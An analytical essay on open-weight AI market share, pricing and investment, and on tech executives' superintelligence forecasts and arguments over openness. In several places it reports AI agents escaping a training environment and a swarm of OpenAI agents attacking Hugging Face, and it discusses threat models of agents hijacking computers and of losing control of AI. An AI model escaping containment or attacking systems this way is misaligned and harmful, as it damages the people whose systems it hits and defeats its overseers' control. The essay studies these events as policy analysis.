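OpenRouter lets developers use models from dozens of companies through one API. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that in mid-2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and received 96% of the revenue. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, describes a very different market a year later.

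Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. The June figures come from its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and the April and July figures come from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. Vaughan-Nichols reported the August figures in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| Service and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
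|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, mid-2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| OpenRouter, first week of December 2025 | 31% | not given |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% |

In October, heise online (2026) reported that the token share on Vercel had passed 70%.

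Much of the growth in tokens comes from agents. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request on OpenRouter in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. An agent that makes 200 requests uses as many tokens as roughly 4,900 requests from people. By November, agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests. A company that moves a few busy agents to a cheap open-weight model can therefore raise open-weight models' share of tokens a lot, even if no one else changes their habits.

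Chinese developers account for most open-weight traffic on OpenRouter. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, seven of them made up 83% of open-weight tokens over the year, and DeepSeek alone made up 46%. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, six of the nine most used models in the week that ended on November 22 were Chinese, with 111 trillion tokens in total, and the other three were American, with 19 trillion.

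These figures don't measure anyone's share of the world market. As Yicai Global points out, OpenRouter's data doesn't capture traffic on developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps or companies' private hardware, so nearly everything people type into ChatGPT is missing. MIT Sloan puts OpenRouter at about 1% of global spending on running models in 2025, and quotes Nagle as saying that its users are more willing than most to try open models. The trend on OpenRouter and Vercel is probably real, but open models' share is likely to be much lower elsewhere.

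### What the models cost

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. The difference was much smaller for Kimi K3. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares July 2026 prices. It includes the cost of putting each model through the whole Artificial Analysis index, which matters because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer:

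| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 |

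The cheapest model here is closed. Kimi K3 cost only 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol and ran at about half the speed.

Publishing a model's weights affects its price mainly by letting other companies sell the same model. Nagle and Yue found up to 19 hosts competing to serve one open model in September 2025. Five sellers offered Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Competition between hosts also limits the original developer's control over pricing. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla, but customers could still look for another host that ran the same weights for less.

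The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. OpenRouter estimates, as reported by 凤凰网科技, that customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28% of the fall, reuse of text that a model had already processed for 33%, and lower launch prices for new models for about 3%.

### Could users save $25 billion a year?

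Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved in 2025 by using open models more. For each week from June to August, they took each closed model on OpenRouter and looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. If they found one, they assumed all the closed model's traffic moved to it. For example, Qwen 235B scored higher than GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price ($0.18 per million tokens against $2.00), yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

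The switch would have cut spending by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and the method of choosing among the better models. Applying the median, 70.6%, to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025 gives a saving of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size give savings of up to $48.3 billion.

Nagle and Yue call it a very strong assumption that OpenRouter's customers resemble customers elsewhere. They also acknowledge that some of the saving was available without open models, since many customers could have switched to a newer, cheaper closed one. Their method counts a model as better if it is cheaper and scores higher on one benchmark, so paying more for reliability counts as waste.

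They also estimated how much more users of open models would have paid if those models hadn't existed, and got only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This probably understates the benefit, because it holds closed models' prices fixed, and their sellers could have charged more without free competitors.

Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition between hosts, not to cheaper technology, so most of the $24.8 billion would be a transfer from the sellers of closed models to their customers.

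### Why many customers don't switch

Taboga argues that the weights are only one part of the service customers buy. A programmer who pays for Claude Code also gets the software around the model, which selects what to send it, runs its commands and handles failures. Banks, hospitals and public bodies want a supplier they can hold liable, and downloading weights doesn't give them one. A company may also have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model.

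Some reasons are simply mistakes. Nagle and Yue met people who believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept what they typed into a Chinese model even on their own hardware. (Their paper also quotes the old line about nobody getting fired for buying IBM, which is hard to refute with a benchmark.)

In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about difficulties, 27% of developers named infrastructure costs, 26% security or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% thought the models weren't good enough. These results fit Taboga's account better than the idea that customers haven't noticed the price.

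Since 2025, though, customers of the gateway services have switched models in large numbers. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that a model on Vercel has a half-life of about six weeks. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Gateway customers can change models by editing a line of code. These figures don't include customers who can't, such as a hospital that has built its records system around one supplier.

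### Where competition increases and where the profit goes

Whether open weights reduce concentration depends on the layer of the industry. Chip makers sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to the companies that develop or host models. Other companies build those models into applications. Taboga argues that open weights move profit between these layers without eliminating it.

Competition has increased most in the sale of access to models. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. The share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by the four leading American developers' closed models fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. DeepSeek now leads, with two of its models handling 80 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 38%, in the week Yicai Global describes. DeepSeek can't exploit this lead as a closed seller could, because rivals may host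 its models too.

Share prices roughly indicate which companies investors expected to lose. After R1, Nvidia fell by 17%, apparently because investors thought developers would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, Nvidia fell by less than 5%. The two biggest losers in Taboga's comparison were then other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), down 35%, and MiniMax, down 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but have other large businesses, lost about 1%. Both periods included company earnings reports, and the second overlapped with a renewed escalation of war between the United States and Iran, so Taboga doesn't claim that the models caused the falls.

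The fear about chips has so far proved wrong. By Taboga's figures, Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, and producing each one requires chips. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that wider use of open models could raise Nvidia's sales. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days of announcing Kimi K3 and had to stop taking new subscribers.

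Application makers also gain, because open weights lower one of their main costs, though competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Open weights have made the market for models more competitive, but there is no sign that they have reduced the market power of the companies that own the compute, and they may have increased it.

### Ball's argument about investment

Dean Ball argued in July 2026, soon after joining OpenAI, that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier training and lead towards the state providing frontier models. In an invented example, a company spends $6 billion training a model, then earns $1 billion a month above running costs until an open-weight equivalent forces the price down. The company makes a profit of $6 billion if the equivalent takes twelve months to arrive, but loses $2 billion if it takes four. Investors who expect a loss won't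 pay for the next model, and if a country still wants one, its government may have to fund it.

The usual reply points to Linux, the free operating system. Software companies in the 1990s also feared that a free substitute would destroy their profits. According to Taboga, free software made products cheaper to build, demand for related products and services grew, and companies learned to sell those. Microsoft went from open hostility to supporting Linux on its own cloud service. On this view, companies will keep funding models they give away because the models bring customers to something else they sell.

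The analogy is weakest on the point Ball cares about. Unlike Linux, where a volunteer can fix a fault in an evening, a frontier training run can't be divided into such small contributions. Taboga concedes that open weights come from expensive corporate projects, and that free software did hurt companies whose main product it replaced. A developer that mostly sells access to its models is in a worse position than Nvidia or Microsoft, which have plenty else to sell. If open developers rely on distilling closed models, less investment in closed models would eventually slow progress on open ones as well.

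Investment has held up since R1. Nvidia's revenue is one sign, although it includes chips for running models as well as training them. Use of the leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even as their share shrank. Total spending there grew 8.4 times from early January to late November 2026. If closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending at the end of that period, their revenue on the platform rose at least sixfold.

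Other figures are more favorable to Ball. The open-weight share of spending on Vercel rose from under 4% in June to 14% in August, and OpenRouter says that since early October its customers' spending hasn't kept pace with their token use. Five months is also too short to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 appeared, but must have decided to train Opus 5 long before.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term bond markets move in opposite directions after open and closed model releases. One explanation it offers is that open models let a wider range of companies invest in developing and applying AI. Another is that investors expect open releases to bring faster growth or a higher risk of human extinction, so the bond data can't show whether open models broaden investment.

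The Chinese government already supports AI developers through funds, public computing centres and vouchers that reduce their costs, according to Taboga, who also warns against treating any particular low price as a subsidy. If this support is important to the developers who publish the strongest models, state money is partly a cause of open weights, whether or not it is also a result of them.

The evidence so far counts against a quick collapse in investment. But it can't show whether companies would have invested more without open competitors, which is what Ball's claim is about.

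### Uses that closed models serve poorly

Some people would want to download a model even if closed ones cost nothing. Uren lists control over private data among the main reasons American companies use Chinese models. That control mattered to Hugging Face after the break-in. Hospitals and banks need it too, though they are also the customers who most want a supplier they can sue.

Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Under its licence, the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to fit on the phone. Such uses barely appear in market data, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that few studies examine what open-weight models contribute to the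 economy. The closest measure it offers is the number of open generative AI projects on GitHub, which reached nearly 150,000 in 2024, about twice as many as the year before.

These are good arguments for open models, but not necessarily for publishing frontier ones. A model that fits on a farmer's phone is far from the frontier, and a rule that covered only the most capable models wouldn't apply to it. Private data is a harder case, because work like Hugging Face's investigation requires a strong model.

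Safety research is even harder to do on closed models. Outsiders can fine-tune some of them through an API, but researchers generally need the weights to test a new defence or study a model's internal workings. Results from a model with eight billion parameters may not apply to one with 2.8 trillion, so some of this research requires the weights of a very large model. A closed developer could let selected researchers work on its weights under supervision, but it would then choose who checks its work.

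## What executives have said about superintelligence

Company leaders often defend their release policies by describing models that don't exist yet. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years has a reason to ask for unusual powers or freedom. Few of these leaders use "superintelligence" in Bostrom's strict sense of an intellect far beyond humans in nearly everything.

### Sam Altman's forecasts

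In May 2023, Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They expected astonishing economic growth and a much better quality of life, but said the technology might threaten humanity's existence.

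In their 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence", Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and restrict any project above a certain level of capability or compute. Companies and open-source projects below that level could continue without licences or audits. They also suggested limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year.

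Sixteen months later, Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, or might take longer. VentureBeat noted that a thousand days is about 2.7 years. Two thousand days after the essay's publication is March 2030, and five thousand days is June 2038, so the forecast can't be proven wrong for a long time. Altman also wanted compute to be cheap and the benefits to be widely shared.

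Altman was surer by June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also wrote that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, apparently because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. Hundreds of millions of people also rely on search engines, so this is weak evidence of superintelligence.

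He proposed that developers first solve alignment, which he described as robustly getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

In 2026 Altman talked more about the singularity, a hypothetical point after which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In July he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In December he told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). The later statement puts the singularity in the future, although he had already said it was here. Neither statement can be checked, because there is no agreed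 threshold for the singularity.

Altman's view of the dangers also changed between July and September. In the July interview, he called AI authoritarianism the biggest risk and warned that things would go very badly if a few people or companies tried to control AI (茄子, 2026, *奥尔特曼最新访谈*). By September he was worrying about the models themselves. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him as saying that they were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that progress on safety would now set OpenAI's pace.

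On November 30, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

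They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". But it can miss the abilities that people worry about. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from later training, so a limit on the base model's perplexity wouldn't have caught them.

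Altman still expects enormous benefits. In the December interview he predicted an end to the common cold and mentioned nanobots and space elevators. He also said he wasn't very confident that starting full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that somebody would have to limit how fast and how far it went.

### Dario Amodei's country of geniuses

Anthropic's chief executive usually writes about "powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2025 he thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to notes kept by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. After the Paris AI summit the next month, Anthropic said it could arrive in those years and would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030.

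A genius of this kind is a lower standard than Bostrom's, since "smarter than almost all humans" allows for a few people who are just as clever. The number of geniuses is what makes Amodei's scenario overwhelming. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a virtual country of 100 million of them, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture and so on. He thought this likely if scaling laws, which link more compute to greater ability, held for another year or two.

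Amodei listed the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Semafor summarises them as AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. The benefits Amodei promises are mostly medical and economic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

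He wants to divide control of such AI within democracies. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely hold it without checks, and he proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Internationally, however, he wants democracies to stay ahead of their adversaries by sharing chips with each other and denying them to those adversaries. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

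By September he had decided that developers, including his own company, must slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one in that attack, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

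In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with speed limits on AI that improves AI. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would begin by waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

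Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's voluntary commitment of 14 days hopelessly inadequate for gaining the year or two that Amodei wants. For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. If the waits simply add up, six waits of 14 days make 84 days, far short of Amodei's target. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law make about 12 to 18 months, which could roughly meet it.

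### Mark Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was "now in sight" because Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. He didn't define the term, but said superintelligence would help its owner reach goals, have adventures and be a better friend, perhaps through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, gave the usual, stricter definition. An assistant could do everything Zuckerberg listed and still fall far short of that definition.

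Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. His larger worry was that superintelligence might replace large parts of society. He contrasted Meta with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity live on handouts.

In his balance-of-power essay of August 2026, Meta's chief executive expected superintelligence within a few years, but he used the word for at least three different things. He applied it to a personal agent like his own, which plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, to an expert in a single field, such as a superintelligent lawyer, and to a self-improving system that might outweigh everyone else in the world combined. Someone could reasonably want personal agents to be widespread while opposing any system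 of the third kind.

### Suleyman, Sutskever, Hassabis, Musk and Huang

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, made the narrower meaning official policy in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants very advanced AI that always serves people, tends to focus on particular problems, and has limits on its autonomy. One example is a "medical superintelligence" that would diagnose illnesses better than doctors do. Like a chess program, it would not count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. Suleyman chose these limits because he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that kept getting smarter than them. According to a Fortune headline, he also predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months.

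Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described superintelligence as something that could learn any job as well as a person and then get better than people at it, rather than something that already knew every job. He expected this in five to 20 years. He had come to think that developers should release powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like. He also said that a cap on the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to impose one. Altman and Brockman proposed something similar a year later.

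Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that AGI would start to emerge between 2030 and 2035, according to Lockwood's notes. AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence, so his forecast implies a later date for superintelligence than most of his rivals give. He has suggested that countries carry out the last steps of development in a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a separate body to inspect other projects.

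Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, has warned about AI for years. According to a 2024 CNBC headline that Lockwood cites, he predicted AI smarter than humans within two years. In July 2026, Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity", the same week that Altman said the same thing.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at Stanford University in March 2024 that when AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. If it means passing any test that people take, he thought AI would manage it within five years. He said AGI by other definitions might be much further off, because scientists still disagree about how human minds work. Others in this debate share his optimism more often than his caution about definitions. Nvidia was among the first to sign the July letter in favour of open weights.

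### The US government's name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so in official US usage the new name covers everything the old one did, including spam filters and banks' fraud detectors.

Over twelve years, the meaning of "superintelligence" has gone from an intellect beyond all humans, to a personal assistant, to any AI at all. Under the last meaning, it is trivially true for an official to say that the government already uses superintelligence, or for a company to say that it has sold it. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* puts the word in quotation marks in describing the administration's new system for policing "superintelligence" developers.

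In 2023 OpenAI's leaders asked for special treatment of superintelligence and warned against applying similar standards to technology far below it. A rule about "Super Intelligence" in the government's sense would apply such standards to that lesser technology unless its drafters added a threshold.

### Which predictions have come true

Most of the forecasts aren't due yet:

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
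|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than humans | 2026 | True in some fields only |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that work out novel insights | 2026 | True |
| Altman, August 2026 | A system inside OpenAI that he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Outsiders can't check it |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The equivalent of a country of geniuses | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Not yet |
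| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks | Perhaps 2027 | Not due |
| Huang, 2024 | AI that passes any human test | 2029 | Not due |
| Altman, 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | Not due |
| OpenAI, 2023 | AI beyond experts in most domains | 2033 | Not due |
| Hassabis | AGI starts to emerge | 2030 to 2035 | Not due |

Altman deserves credit for the second row, because an AI has now produced a novel insight. In November 2026, an AI wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out, and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proof as throwing the mathematical world into disarray. The proof also fulfils a prediction that Altman made to the newspaper Die Welt in September 2025, about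 14 months earlier. He said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things that people can't (Fortune, 2025).

Amodei's forecasts for powerful AI have slipped, but more slowly than sceptics imply when they sometimes complain that superintelligence is always two years away. In January 2025, his likely range ended in December 2027, nearly three years later. In June 2026, he expected powerful AI in another year or two, which puts the end of the range in mid-2028. The end date therefore moved back by about six months over seventeen months.

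The forecast about AGI inside OpenAI is the least useful one here. According to the Time interview that Lockwood quotes, Altman said in August that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. The forecast depends on what Altman chooses to call AGI, so he can say it has come true whenever he likes. The year before, he had described AGI as "not a super-useful term".

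### Some fields and nearly all fields

Altman's remark that models are superhuman in many of their capabilities is fair. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no person had managed to do in more than 160 years. Sanders reports that Anthropic and OpenAI researchers also separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, which they disclosed in a joint statement on December 5.

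The claim about nearly all fields needs different evidence, because success in one field may not carry over to another. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof line by line. A system can therefore test an enormous number of ideas quickly, without needing a laboratory or anybody's permission.

Progress is much slower in medicine. Altman acknowledged in December that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data are limited. In September, Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in a trial of rentosertib, a lung disease drug it created with generative AI. The trial needs 320 patients and 52 weeks, and a more capable model wouldn't shorten that time.

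Amodei hopes that most major diseases can be cured in five to ten years. By his own figures, a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. At that speed, a drug would have to enter the process by 2028 or 2029 to be approved by 2036. He wants regulators to accept more AI simulation and approve effective drugs faster, and his forecast probably depends on their doing so.

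Forecasting tests cover a broader range of subjects than mathematics tests do, including elections, wars, prices and science. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. But humans led by 0.26 points per question when Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats this as a statistical tie. In spring 2025, humans had led by 20 points.

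Catching up with professionals that quickly is remarkable, but Bostrom's definition requires AI to greatly exceed them in almost every field. By that standard nobody has built a superintelligence, but a system could become dangerous long before it met the definition. The swarm that Amodei fears would need to be good at hacking and at coordinating its agents. It could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without being able to write a decent novel or run a clinical trial. Recursive self-improvement likewise depends mainly on skill at AI research.

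AI could also be dangerous without having goals of its own. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack wasn't a sign of the singularity, because the agents were trying to finish a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. That is a good answer to Altman and Musk, but the agents still attacked Hugging Face.

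### "It is inevitable, so we should build it first"

OpenAI's leaders gave a version of this argument in 2023. They wrote that stopping superintelligence would be difficult because the benefits are tremendous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are building it. They concluded, "So we have to get it right." Amodei's version is that if careful companies don't build the technology, authoritarian powers may have it instead.

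Even if somebody is bound to build superintelligence, it doesn't follow that any particular company should. The argument also needs the premise that the company's involvement makes the outcome safer, after accounting for how much it speeds up everyone else.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company working alone would finish in six years with a 20% chance of disaster. A more careful company joins, and the race cuts the time to three years. Because it is rushed, the careless company now has a 30% chance of disaster if it finishes first, while the careful one has a 20% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 25%, so the careful company has increased the risk. If it had joined without speeding anything up, and the chance of disaster had been 10% if it won and 20% if the careless company won, the overall chance would have fallen to 15%.

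Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that being ahead accelerates the field, but that a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better safety practices, because they compete for the same staff and customers. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. It might, but it's hard to tell without knowing how fast other companies would have moved without it.

The case for building superintelligence first also assumes that the winner can do something lasting with its lead. Open-weight models have recently been three to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that continued, a careful company that built superintelligence first would have less than a year before less careful people had it too, unless it used the time to stop them. In October 2026 Altman told employees about three ways in which people in the industry have proposed to develop AI safely. In one of them, The Information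 reports, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning their AI chips. That is the outcome that would make being first valuable, but Altman has argued against a single superintelligence, as Parekh (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future, as Anthropic Goes Public*.

Both companies have also weakened the claim of inevitability by asking for limits. If a law can hold back a new model for 90 days, or stop developers at a threshold until they have better safeguards, people have some choice about when superintelligence arrives. Companies like OpenAI also helped cause the falling costs and growing number of developers that OpenAI's leaders cited in 2023.

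### "It is dangerous, so few should hold it"

Zuckerberg says his competitors believe that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". It's hard to find a competitor who puts it that way. Amodei wants checks on both companies and governments, and Altman has said he opposes control by a few. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios still expected critics to accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

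The argument for limiting frontier AI to a few developers assumes that the danger grows with the number of people who have the technology, and that the few who keep it will be honest and competent. The first assumption is plausible for misuse, but much less so for loss of control, which can happen with only one developer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside one of the best-funded closed companies in the world, and having fewer such companies wouldn't have prevented the attack.

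If the main danger is losing control, then nobody should build the system until somebody knows how to control it. Altman and Brockman came close to saying so in November. Unlike a policy of letting a short list of companies build the system, this one would bind those companies too.

### "It is empowering, so all should hold it"

Zuckerberg argues at length that everyone should have superintelligence so that power stays balanced, but his argument relies on shifting between two meanings of "superintelligence". If it means an assistant that plans recipes and tutors children, then of course everyone should be able to have one, and no theory about the balance of power is needed to justify that. The theory matters a great deal if superintelligence means a system that could overpower the rest of the world, but then it's no longer obvious that giving it to everyone is safe.

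Zuckerberg's argument assumes that what empowers each person doesn't endanger everyone else. This is true of literacy and mostly true of computers, but not of the ability to design a pathogen. Zuckerberg says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge, but in biology the first example might be the harm people wanted to prevent. Even where the assumption holds, the argument mostly supports wide access, which doesn't require open weights.

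In 2025, Altman wanted developers to solve alignment first and then spread superintelligence widely. They haven't solved it, and by December 2026 his priorities had changed. He said that limiting how fast and how far AI improves itself seemed more important than making sure everybody could use new models before companies used them for automated research.

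## Companies' positions on openness compared with their conduct and interests

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, warns that some open ones could be dangerous. Nvidia's chief executive wants more open models, and his company sells the chips that people need to run them. Each side has accused the other of presenting its commercial interests as principles.

### What a commercial interest can show

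A company's argument for open or closed development may be right even if the company would benefit from its acceptance. That interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new open-weight model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A competitor would warn people about it 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% of the time if it weren't, because the warning helps the competitor's business either way. Hearing that warning should raise your estimate only to about 53%. The model's own developer would lose customers by giving the same warning, so suppose it would do so 40% of the time if the model were dangerous and 2% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning from the developer should raise your estimate to about 95%. The competitor's warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it gives no reason to think the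 model is safe.

Statements against a company's interest deserve more weight, as do actions that harm its interests. The company must have expected the harm, though, or the action is weak evidence of its motives. A developer's warning about its own model can also serve as advertising, since a model that is dangerously good at hacking is probably good at programming too. When others have tested a company's claim, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3's hacking ability, nobody has to take the company's word for it.

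### OpenAI's early plan to become less open

In its founding announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. It expected to focus better on benefiting people because it was "free from financial obligations". In the announcement, OpenAI didn't promise to publish trained models or say that its openness might be temporary.

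Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, was already arguing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He made the case to colleagues in an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails. He was responding to a blog post titled *Should AI Be Open?*, which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had passed on with a request for counter-arguments. Sutskever accepted much of the post's worry. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware. He said the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, then co-chair, replied "Yup".

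Sutskever wrote the email privately, when OpenAI had no product to protect, so it is better evidence of what the company's leaders believed than a press release would be. It shows that they had a safety argument for closing before they had a commercial one. But Sutskever also thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat noted. When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a public answer to Musk's lawsuit, it ended the quotation just before those words.

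The commercial argument came soon afterwards. In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Its founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but by OpenAI's account the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. In late 2017 the leaders decided to create a for-profit company.

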